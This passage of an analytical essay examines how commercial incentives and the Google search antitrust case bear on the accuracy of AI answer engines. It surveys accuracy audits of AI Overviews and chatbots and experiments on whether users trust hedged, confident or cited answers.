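The emails are good evidence that revenue targets put pressure on the people responsible for search. They don't show that anyone turned off spelling correction or made the rankings worse, and the best-known message is from a manager resisting the pressure. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Moulton described a strict firewall that stops people in search from seeing revenue numbers. That may well be true of engineers, but the head of search was discussing revenue with colleagues from advertising.

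Moulton also said that Google tries to count extra searches for the same task as a burden on the user. An answer engine needs a similar rule, because if it counts every follow-up question as a sign of success, an answer that leaves out something important will look better than a complete one.

### From ranked links to written answers

The 2020 experiment can help show whether Google loses money when search quality falls, but it can't show whether AI answers are false. Google ran it about four years before launching AI Overviews, when its main product was still a ranked list of pages. The raters' scores measured how well the results served the person searching. A page can score well and still contain a false statement. A written answer can also mislead readers through the same qualities that satisfy them.

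The financial result may not apply to answer engines either. Users notice a bad list of links more easily than a false answer, so false answers may lose Google less revenue. But people may blame Google more for a mistake in its own words than for one on a website it links to, in which case false answers would lose it more.

A company could measure how errors affect return visits and revenue by repeating the experiment with answers. It would leave out an optional fact-checking step for a random group of users, count the additional errors, and compare that group with other users. People would have to count the errors by checking answers against reliable sources, because neither revenue nor user satisfaction shows how many there are.

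### What defaults do to the penalty for poor quality

The experiment took place in a market where most searches reached Google through a default setting. The District Court found that about half of US queries to general search engines went through access points covered by the disputed contracts, including 28 percent under the agreement with Apple. Another 20 percent came through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users had downloaded themselves, which also default to Google.

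Many people don't notice which search engine they are using. In a small 2015 study, Google secretly switched 26 iPhone users from its own search engine to Bing, and 12 didn't notice. Those who did notice were interested in switching back but felt little urgency. In 2020, more than half of the US iPhone users Google surveyed were unsure which search engine Apple's Safari browser used.

Google expected losing a default placement to cost it far more than losing a point of quality. In 2020 it projected internally that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its queries on iPhones and iPads if Apple replaced it as the default, reducing its net revenue by $28.2 billion to $32.7 billion. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the estimate above of about $1 billion to $1.4 billion for lower quality, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a company gains more by spending on placement than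 on quality. Google spent much more on placement than on everything else in search.

Quality still matters when a search engine is the default. Bing has about 80 percent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but Google has 80 percent of searches across all Windows computers. Most of these now go through Chrome, which people have to download, but Google already had that share when Chrome launched. Mehta accepted that defaults influence people less when the product is poor or unfamiliar. This partly supports Nayak's warning about inflection points, since habitual users may not notice a slight decline in quality, while a steep one makes them look for something else.

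In 2014 Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as the default search engine in its Firefox browser. Google's *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026) uses the episode to argue that search engines win on quality. According to PPC Land's account of the brief, users disliked Yahoo's results and searched less through the default, and Yahoo responded by showing more ads, which made the experience worse still. Mozilla eventually went back to Google. This is one party's version of events, but Yahoo's reaction is what Zhang and colleagues' model would predict when users are likely to leave anyway.

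### Why Neeva failed

Neeva was a subscription search engine co-founded by Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business. It began by showing results from Bing, then built its own index and used AI to rank pages, until it could answer about 60 percent of queries by itself. It left the market within four years of entering it.

Google argued that Neeva failed because of its subscription model. The District Court said this was "not the full story". Ramaswamy testified that Neeva couldn't become even an optional search provider on most major browsers, and that too few people ever began using it regularly. The court found that the lack of access to efficient distribution had contributed significantly to Neeva's failure.

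Neeva is therefore a poor test of whether people will pay for better answers, because so few people made a habit of using it. Its failure does show that a subscription can't protect accuracy if the service has no practical way to reach subscribers. ChatGPT has since reached more than a billion people without being the default search engine in Safari or Chrome, so reaching subscribers may be easier for answer engines than it was for Neeva.

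### What the court ordered in 2025

In the 2024 ruling, Mehta wrote that AI might one day transform search, "but not anytime soon". In the remedies opinion of 2 September 2025, he treated generative AI as a serious emerging threat to search engines. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment that December, restates the reasoning that chatbots that draw on search results do a similar job to search engines, so the remedies had to stop Google from extending its dominance to AI. The remedies cover AI products for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a principal function. Mehta also noted that search engines and AI products each still had uses that the other lacked.

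Google had itself offered to give up exclusive terms in its distribution contracts, and to let browser makers choose another default on certain devices or in certain modes. Mehta considered such limits a start but wanted rivals to have some of what the exclusive contracts had denied them. The judgment therefore requires Google to share information with qualified competitors. PPC Land lists the main terms:

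- Google must disclose its search index once, and must hand over data on how users interact with results on a continuing basis.
- For five years it must also supply competitors with search results and text ads, an arrangement known as syndication.

The judgment runs for six years, and most of it took effect on 3 February 2026. Competitors must meet security standards and show every year that they still plan to compete. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo should have no difficulty with this annual check.

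Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or to require screens where users choose a search engine. He also let Google keep paying for default placement because he feared that a ban would harm the companies it pays. He conceded that these companies would have a reason to stay with Google, which can pay more than anyone else.

Better data and search results could help a rival answer engine find better pages, but they won't ensure that it reports those pages correctly. Syndicated ads would make it easier for a new engine to fund itself with advertising. If it did, it would face many of the same incentives as Google.

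### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026), and the Justice Department and a group of states filed theirs on 3 February (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026).

Google argues that it won its position by offering a better product and that Apple and Mozilla remained free to promote its rivals. It also says the market should include specialised services such as Amazon, which compete for the commercial queries that bring in money. On the remedies, Google objects that the court never established how much of Google's market position came from the contracts. It also sees no legal basis for helping AI companies whose products didn't exist when the conduct took place.

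The U.S. Department of Justice defends the ruling and cites the 2020 experiment as evidence that Google could harm competition among general search engines. In its own appeal, the department asks for the ban on payments that Mehta refused. The states also want the ban, and Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that without it, Google can buy future defaults with "the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

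The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the Justice Department filed its final brief on 21 October 2026. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides had jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December. The appeal was still undecided in early December. In the lower court, the parties are disputing the details of the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's claim that the enforcers are demanding more than Mehta ordered.

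In its appeal, Google largely accepts the trial court's account of the facts but challenges the legal tests that Mehta applied to them. The appeals court could therefore uphold or overturn the ruling without deciding whether Mehta or Moulton interpreted the 2020 experiment correctly.

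## Measuring how often answers are wrong or unsupported

Google's 2020 experiment measured how much poor search results cost the company, but it didn't count false statements. Outsiders can count those without the company's help by asking an answer engine questions and checking its replies, which researchers call an accuracy audit. The audits of 2025 and 2026 have produced headline error rates from 9 percent to more than 60 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors asked and counted as an error.

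### How an audit works

An error rate applies only to questions like the ones in the sample. The best sample would be a random draw from real searches, but the companies keep those records private. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, instead ran 55,393 searches from Google's public list of trending searches in March and April 2026. That list probably misses routine questions like the one about the green pool, which people ask every summer but which never makes the news.

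The auditor also has to keep the test conditions constant. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, a chatbot's reply can change with the date, the subscription tier, the user's location and language, and earlier conversations. Xu and colleagues ran every search from Northern Virginia in a fresh browser with no history. Even under constant conditions, an engine may answer a question correctly once and wrongly a few seconds later, so the auditor has to ask each question several times. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of the sources behind mental health answers, annotators ran every question five times. They also tested the public products separately from the models that the same companies sell to developers, because a product adds its own system for finding and citing pages.

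Evaluators need to grade whether an answer is true separately from whether its cited source supports it. Copilot once told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but the BBC article it cited was from 2006, so the answer was almost 20 years out of date. A reliable source can also contradict the answer that cites it. Several chatbots confirmed a false claim that Iran had attacked a Pakistani-flagged tanker and cited a Snopes article that debunked it, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Publishers can't control AI answers. They can't ignore them either*.

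In a large audit, a language model usually grades the answers, and even a few grading mistakes can greatly distort the error count when wrong answers are rare. Suppose five answers in 100 are wrong, and the grader catches all five but also fails 4 percent of the 95 correct ones. It will report about nine errors, nearly twice the true number. People therefore have to grade a sample by hand and use it to correct the total.

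In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited health answers using HallOumi, a model that checks statements against their sources. HallOumi agreed with human graders on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the other 19, people found support where HallOumi found none, and in the remaining three the reverse was true. HallOumi therefore counted 13 too few supported statements in that sample, and the researchers raised their overall estimate of supported statements to allow for this.

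The last step is to report margins of error for each type of question. A measured error rate of 9 percent has a margin of a little under one percentage point either way if it is based on 4,326 answers, but about ten points if it is based on 30. Error rates for individual questions can also differ widely, which an average doesn't show. When European and North American broadcasters tested news answers, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a serious problem other than sourcing, compared with 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

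### The Oumi test

Oumi, an AI startup, ran the best-known audit of Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. The Star also published the Times article, under the title *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test language models. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved its overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

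Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to compare each overview with the known answer, and a newer version of HallOumi to check every claim against the cited sources. The share of correct overviews rose from 85 percent to 91 percent. But among the correct ones, the share with at least one claim that the sources didn't fully support also rose, from 37 percent to 56 percent.

Together, these figures mean about 54 of every 100 overviews were both correct and fully supported in October, but only about 40 were in February. Google's answers became more accurate but harder to check. When someone asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. Of its three sources, one didn't give the date, another was inexact, and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years.

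Oumi's standard for support is strict, since one unsupported side remark fails a whole overview. The sources supported 67 percent of individual claims. Oumi's standard for accuracy is looser and covers only the question asked, so an overview that gave the right year for the museum but the wrong street would count as correct.

Oumi also analysed only overviews whose citations all pointed to specific passages it could find. It dropped those that cited a PDF or a whole page, and they may have been better or worse than the rest. Oumi could not see everything Google had given Gemini, so some claims may have come from another part of the cited page.

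### Which of Google's objections hold

Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches. Ortiz gives Google's full case in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*.

The complaint that SimpleQA contains wrong answers is fair but limited. Google has built a smaller version with fact-checked answers, and Oumi notes that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points. A difference of three points wouldn't change the conclusion that most overviews are correct, but it could account for a third of a 9 percent error rate.

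AI grading is a small problem for the 91 percent accuracy figure, because checking whether an overview gives the same year as the answer key takes little judgment. The 56 percent figure on source support is less secure, because support is harder to judge. Oumi's published check of the source-support grader covered 25 overviews and found it almost always right, but Agnoli and colleagues found that the public version of HallOumi leaned towards "unsupported". The newer version may do so less.

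Google's strongest objection is that the questions are unrepresentative. OpenAI kept a question only if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had gotten it wrong, so SimpleQA is harder for language models than a random set of factual questions. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid". But OpenAI also required every question to have a single indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. This excludes breaking news and most requests for advice, on which overviews may do worse. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the error rate on ordinary searches is above or below 9 percent.

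Google could settle the matter by having independent graders check overviews from a random sample of its own searches. It has published that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28 percent of the time when working without search. It says AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology told Ortiz that Google had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data.

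### Fifty-seven million wrong answers an hour

News coverage of the Oumi test often converted the error rate into a number of wrong answers. TechSpot reported that users could be seeing more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 571 million an hour, and a tenth of that is 57 million.

This assumes that every search produces an overview. If overviews appear on 42 percent of searches, the count falls to about 24 million wrong answers an hour. In *Google AI Overviews*, Chandler (2026) assumed that overviews appear on 50 percent of searches and have an error rate of 9 percent, which gives 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour. Xu and colleagues found overviews on only 13.7 percent of trending searches, but on 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. At 13.7 percent, the count would be about 8 million an hour.

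The estimate applies an error rate from difficult trivia to everything people search for, so it would be unreliable even if we knew exactly how often overviews appear. Suppose four in five overviews answer easy questions and are wrong 2 percent of the time, while the rest answer hard ones and are wrong 15 percent of the time. The average error rate would be 4.6 percent, and the count would drop from 24 million to 11 million. If people mostly asked for advice that overviews often got wrong, the count would rise. We can reasonably conclude only that it is probably in the millions.

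### Why estimates of source support differ

Three audits of AI Overviews in 2026 checked whether sources supported each claim, and their results differed widely. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages failed to support 11 percent of 98,020 claims. The pages conflicted with 4.1 percent and didn't address the other unsupported claims. Oumi found that 33 percent were unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues estimated 43 percent for health answers after correcting for HallOumi's mistakes, and a further 20.8 percent of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

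Differences in the questions explain part of this. Trending searches are often about events that many pages describe, while SimpleQA questions cover obscure facts and the health questions were long and detailed. The graders also saw different evidence. Oumi compared each claim with the cited passage and the page's title and address, whereas Xu and colleagues used the whole page. A claim supported only by a later paragraph would fail Oumi's test but pass theirs.

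Even when a small share of claims is unsupported, most overviews can contain at least one. The claims in Xu and colleagues' audit came from roughly 7,600 overviews, with an average of about 13 claims each. If each claim independently had an 11 percent chance of being unsupported, only about 22 percent of overviews would have no unsupported claims. Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain overviews, which would make the share without any higher than 22 percent.

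Such faults could do the most harm in answers about health. A Guardian article that Oumi lists among related coverage reported that AI Overviews were putting people at risk with misleading health advice. In an audit from 16 to 18 September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues measured how common the problem was across 3,611 HealthBench questions, which they sent to Google. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, with criteria written by doctors for what a good answer to each question should and shouldn't contain.

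Overviews appeared for 96.4 percent of the questions and earned 38.2 percent of the available points. They scored much higher on accuracy (54.2 percent) than on completeness (21.6 percent), which covers key steps, caveats and warning signs. Ordinary fact-checking misses such omissions. For some questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of the overviews for those questions made such a claim.

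Better source support was not associated with greater accuracy in this audit. Among overviews on high-risk questions, 17.6 percent had no citations, compared with 6.4 percent on low-risk questions. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared in none of the cited pages.

These scores would probably be higher for everyday searches. The questions averaged 44 words, and HealthBench gives credit for asking the user for missing details, which suits a chatbot better than a summary on a results page. The researchers also graded only the overviews against the doctors' criteria, so we don't know how someone who read the top five links would have fared.

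### What audits of news answers add

In the largest international audit of news answers, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), to which most of the broadcasters belong, ran the project with the BBC. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

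The researchers found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. The assistants were about equally accurate, with significant errors in 18 to 22 percent of their answers. But Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, while none of the others exceeded 24 percent. Gemini's higher overall rate of significant problems, 76 percent compared with 30 to 37 percent for the others, therefore does not mean that it stated far more falsehoods.

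The journalists worked for organisations that compete with answer engines for readers, and they often judged how an assistant had treated their own employer's work. Each question also began by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's sources where possible, which few ordinary users would do. Both factors could have affected the scores, especially those for sourcing.

The EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but no second international round appears to have been published by early December 2026. Other organisations have tested newer models.

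NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of chatbots and ordinary search results. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Pages of search links failed to challenge the stories more often than the chatbots did, even though NPR passed any page with at least one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood. AI summaries on results pages failed more often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed on most of those for which they appeared.

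Google correctly objected that such questions are rare, so the test is a poor measure of everyday accuracy. It is useful as a comparison, because an error rate of 25 percent is still lower than the alternative's would have been.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current. Several also left out necessary qualifications, giving a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* had reported the same fault in September 2025, when the consumer group Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools. ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Meta AI all missed that only some broadband companies have signed up to a voluntary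 code on speeds.

### What an audit needs to say anything about incentives

Which? also found something that looks like commercial influence. When testers asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge high fees, alongside the government's free tool. But ChatGPT did this before it carried any ads. Google keeps ads out of its health overviews, so ads matched to the text can't explain the poor source support that Agnoli and colleagues found there. Linking errors to income therefore requires comparing answers produced under different commercial incentives.

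Comparing companies is the simplest approach, but it can mislead badly. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports on 12,542 answers about news and current affairs from four chatbots in 2026. ChatGPT, which carries ads, made at least one factual error in about 9 percent of its answers. The rate was 25 percent for Gemini, 43 percent for Grok and 41 percent for Claude, which doesn't carry ads. Taken at face value, these figures would suggest that advertising makes answers more accurate.

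Answer length alone could produce some of that gap. If 2 percent of claims are wrong, an answer with ten claims has an 18 percent chance of containing an error, and one with 30 claims has a 45 percent chance. A chatbot that gives more detail will therefore look less accurate by this measure, even if its error rate per claim is the same. Forum AI also relied on AI judges that disagreed with its experts 14 percent of the time, which is higher than the error rate it reports for ChatGPT.

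Comparing free and paid versions from one company removes some of the differences between companies. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism did this in February 2025, with models that have since been replaced. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses.

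The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often. Suppose a free tool answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, while the paid tool answers 90 and gets 30 wrong. Both get a third of their answers wrong, but the paid tool gives 50% more wrong answers. An audit comparing free and paid tiers therefore has to report refusals as well as errors. It should also check that both tiers run the same model.

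Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in its first study, in December 2024, to 37 percent in the 2025 round. That drop is too large to be chance, but the questions had changed as well as the models, and the second round was less likely to include fast-moving stories. The BBC had also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants. The Oumi test kept the same questions while Google changed the model, so it can show that answers became less well supported by their sources, but not whether money had anything to do with it.

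A stronger design would combine these comparisons. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it was bringing ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries. An auditor could ask the free version the same questions in those countries and in similar countries without ads, before and after the ads arrive. If the error rate rose from 10 to 12 percent where ads appeared and from 10 to 11 percent elsewhere, the ads would account for one percentage point of the increase. The design would still miss any effect of incentives built into the model itself.

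It would also need a very large sample. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing an error rate of 10 percent from one of 11 percent takes nearly 15,000 answers in each group, more than Forum AI collected from all four chatbots together. Using the same questions for both groups reduces that number, because a difficult question then affects both equally.

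## Testing whether users prefer confident answers to hedged and sourced ones

Audits count errors but don't measure whether users mind them or prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Google had to decide how confident to sound long before language models wrote its answers, because of featured snippets, which are passages it copies from web pages into a box above the other results. Google explained in 2018 that the box reverses the usual format by putting the page's text before its link.

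### Google's "one true answer"

In March 2017 Danny Sullivan, who founded the trade site Search Engine Land, complained that Google's snippet box presented one page's claim as the "One True Answer". Search Engine Land's *Google’s “One True Answer” problem* describes snippets stating that Barack Obama was planning a coup and that several US presidents had belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. Fortune (2017) reported another snippet, taken from a Christian fundamentalist site, that called the dinosaurs' disappearance a myth for indoctrinating children.

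Anyone who scrolled down from the coup snippet would have found an ABC News story debunking the rumour. People who asked Google's smart speaker, Google Home, heard only the snippet, after "According to" and the site's name.

Sullivan saw a commercial reason for this. Google Home could answer far more questions than Amazon's Echo, which relied on databases and vetted sources, and Sullivan expected Google to tolerate some bad publicity to keep that lead. Sullivan proposed that the speaker begin answers with "Here's our best guess", and doubted that complaints would expose the worst snippets. People who ask whether Obama is planning a coup may be pleased to hear that he is, and people who would object to that answer seldom ask the question.

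Google made several changes over the next five years. In 2018 it began showing more than one snippet for ambiguous searches. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Multifaceted Featured Snippets Focuses On Multi-Intent Queries* (2018) gives the example "garden needs full sun?", which could mean either which plants need full sun or what counts as full sun. Search Engine Land reported that Google was also considering several boxes for questions on which publishers had "legitimate diverse perspectives".

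In 2022 Google started using a language model to check whether several high-quality sources agreed with the large-type text above a snippet. It also showed 40 percent fewer snippets for questions with a false premise, according to Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM*. These changes should have made wrong snippets rarer, partly because Google would more often show no snippet, but they didn't make the remaining ones sound less confident. Google still tells users that there is usually only one snippet box.

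*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment run in March and April 2024. The researchers showed 4,927 US adults answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. The answers came from an early version of AI Overviews. One group of about 800 people knew that AI had written them. The researchers showed another group the same text laid out as featured snippets and told them that AI had not written it. Everyone rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale.

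The snippet format added little to the trust people already placed in the text. Trust was only 0.04 points higher in the snippet group, which could easily be chance. People in that group were slightly more willing to share the answers with a friend, by 0.14 points. No group saw a list of links that disagreed with one another, so the experiment can't show how much a single boxed answer changes beliefs compared with ordinary results.

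### Confidence, sourcing and being right

The claim that users prefer confident answers often merges three preferences. Users may like confidence itself, in which case the engine loses customers by hedging, even when the hedge is accurate. They may like seeing sources, in which case links attract them whether or not the linked pages support the answer. Or they may like being right, and put up with hedges that help them make better decisions.

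A company could cheaply satisfy users who like the look of sourcing by adding links it hadn't checked. Spending money on accuracy would pay off if users preferred correct answers and could tell when they were getting them.

Trust is a poor measure of these preferences, because someone who trusts a doubtful answer less after reading a hedge may appreciate the warning.

### What a hedge costs

Li and Aral gave another group the same AI answers with coloured highlighting. Green marked statements with valid references, and orange marked claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points and willingness to share by 0.18. These effects are small, since trust ratings typically varied by more than a point even among people with similar backgrounds.

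Li and Aral conclude that displaying an engine's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low. Their data support a narrower conclusion, because people saw either orange highlighting alone or orange and green together, never green alone. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both. If the two versions appeared about equally often, using both colours barely reduced trust, while orange alone reduced it by about 0.33 points. Since orange marked claims that other sources disputed, it was sensible to trust those answers less.

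People pay attention to verbal hedges. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on 4 percent of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 percent of those beginning "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent of those beginning "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses for each phrase, but a gap of 92 points is far too large to be chance.

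In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to each judge how likely 40 answers from language models were to be correct. Hedges at the start of an answer lowered their estimates and longer explanations raised them, but the extra length didn't help them spot errors.

The researchers paired correct answers with wrong ones and counted how often people had more confidence in the correct one. Guessing would give 50 percent. People scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78 percent. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes that the models' usual explanations didn't convey.

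Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an engine that hedges appropriately by keeping only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated, but their own multiple-choice answers didn't become more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, and a warning that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone with no better source.

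In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023 and let them consult other sources. Three of the four groups also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Half of these answers were wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was correct.

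| What participants saw | Correct final answers | Wish to use the engine (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Half the AI answers hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Half the AI answers hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but") | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | not asked |

First-person hedges helped people reach correct answers but made them less keen to use the engine. This is fairly direct evidence that an engine can lose appeal by helping its users. One participant complained that the engine was too "non-committal" to trust, but on average, people who saw the hedges rated its competence and honesty almost the same as people who didn't.

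Impersonal hedges didn't reduce people's wish to use the engine. They may also have helped less, since the improvement in correct answers was small enough to be due to chance. A company might be able to hedge without losing business by choosing milder words, but possibly only because fewer users would act on the warning.

Hedges can also lead users to check answers elsewhere. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet themselves for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the unhedged ones. Checking is good for accuracy, but OpenAI may not want ChatGPT users to go to Google to do it.

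Hedging looked unusually helpful in this experiment because half the answers were wrong. A first-person hedge raised the share of correct decisions from 43.6 to 52.0 percent when the engine was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2 to 89.2 percent when the engine was right. If these effects carried over to an engine that is wrong 10 percent of the time, its users would decide correctly in 87.3 percent of cases if it never hedged, 85.5 percent if it hedged every answer, and 88.2 percent if it hedged only its wrong answers.

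On these numbers, hedging every answer helps users only if more than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. The numbers are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error. They support the earlier argument that whether hedging is worthwhile depends on calibration, and they extend it from the company's profit to the user's decisions.

### Links that few people check

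Li and Aral also found that adding links to the AI answers raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. For seven of the nine searches, they also made a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in these versions was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked slightly more, but they showed no sign of noticing the bad links. Links raised trust even in an answer that recommended governments fight inflation with higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. One of the answer's sources was an article about fighting deflation. The test of bad links was mild, though, because the researchers replaced only one link per answer, and someone who followed a different link could have found a page that supported the text.

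In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), visitors to a website typed in their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems side by side and could vote for the one they preferred. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025. They scored each answer and converted the difference between two scores into a chance of winning the vote, using the same kind of formula as Zhang and colleagues' model of returning users.

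The researchers estimated how much each feature of an answer adds to its score. One extra unit on their citation-count scale adds 0.21, which raises an evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent. One extra unit of length adds 0.33, which raises the chance to 58 percent. Length mattered less when people wanted to look up a fact, but fewer than a fifth of the questions were fact lookups.

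For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether the cited pages supported the answers. When an answer had supporting citations, they added 0.29 to its score, and irrelevant ones added 0.27, so either kind raised the answer's chance of winning to about 57 percent. Citations that contradicted the answer had no clear effect.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many citations probably makes many claims, and voters may have liked the detail. For some of the irrelevant citations, the model had inferred slightly more than was on the page. Models that reason at length before answering cited fewer sources than comparable models and tended to win more often, so voters weren't simply counting links.

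Li and Aral's experiment partly addresses this weakness because they assigned the links at random. Links by themselves raise trust slightly, and people in both studies responded little to the quality of the sources. The preference for links is the best supported of the three, and it gives companies a reason to display them but very little reason to check them.

An older study appears to show that good citations make an engine less popular. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023. Paid annotators rated how useful each answer seemed, then checked its citations. On average, 74.5 percent of the citations supported their sentences. Engines with a higher percentage tended to be rated less useful, with a correlation of −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

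That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because we can reproduce it from four points, one for each engine. Bing Chat is at one end, with 89.5 percent of its citations supporting the text and a usefulness rating of 4.34 out of 5, and YouChat is at the other, with 63.6 percent and 4.62. The engines differed in many other ways, so the figures don't show that better citations would make any one engine seem less useful.

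Liu and colleagues think copying was the cause. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, which made its citations accurate but its answer useless. An engine that faithfully summarised relevant pages could do well on both citation accuracy and usefulness.

The result also suggests that users don't always reward visible sources. YouChat seemed the most useful of the four even though its citations fully supported only 11 percent of its statements and many statements had no citation.

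### Whether users reward being right

A side experiment by Miroyan and colleagues offers some evidence that people recognise accuracy. They compared two versions of Google's Gemini, one with web search and one without, on a general chatbot site with in-text citations turned off. Overall, the version with search received 143 votes and the one without received 156, with 245 ties. But for factual questions, people preferred the version with search.

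Visible citations can't explain that preference. The researchers attribute it to the precise dates, names and figures that search provides. Search probably made those details more accurate, but an invented date looks as precise as a real one. The votes could therefore reflect a preference for accuracy or only for precision.

People might care more about accuracy if mistakes had consequences for them, but the experiments on trust and hedging provide little evidence either way. Li and Aral, Steyvers and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all paid participants a fixed sum, so a wrong decision did not reduce their pay. The medical questions concerned serious subjects but not the participants' own health. Voters on Search Arena asked their own questions and presumably cared about the answers, but they voted before they could act on them.

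Learning whether an answer was right could affect users' preferences as much as the stakes do. Kim's participants rated the engine before the researchers reminded them that some of its answers were wrong. Those who then learned that a hedge had saved them from a mistake might have come to like the hedges, or they might have lost patience with an engine that was wrong half the time.

Experience changes people's preferences in search. Google's study of ad quality found that users gradually learned whether ads were worth clicking, and Allcott and colleagues found that people thought better of Bing after using it. In both cases, people could judge the results for themselves, which they often can't do with factual answers.

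Other people's ratings could in principle fill this gap. Li and Aral told some participants what percentage of users had found an answer helpful, but chose the percentage at random. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the percentage was low than when it was high, so people evidently follow such ratings even when they are meaningless. If the raters couldn't spot errors either, displaying their ratings or training a model on them would only spread the errors.

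### An experiment that could separate the preferences

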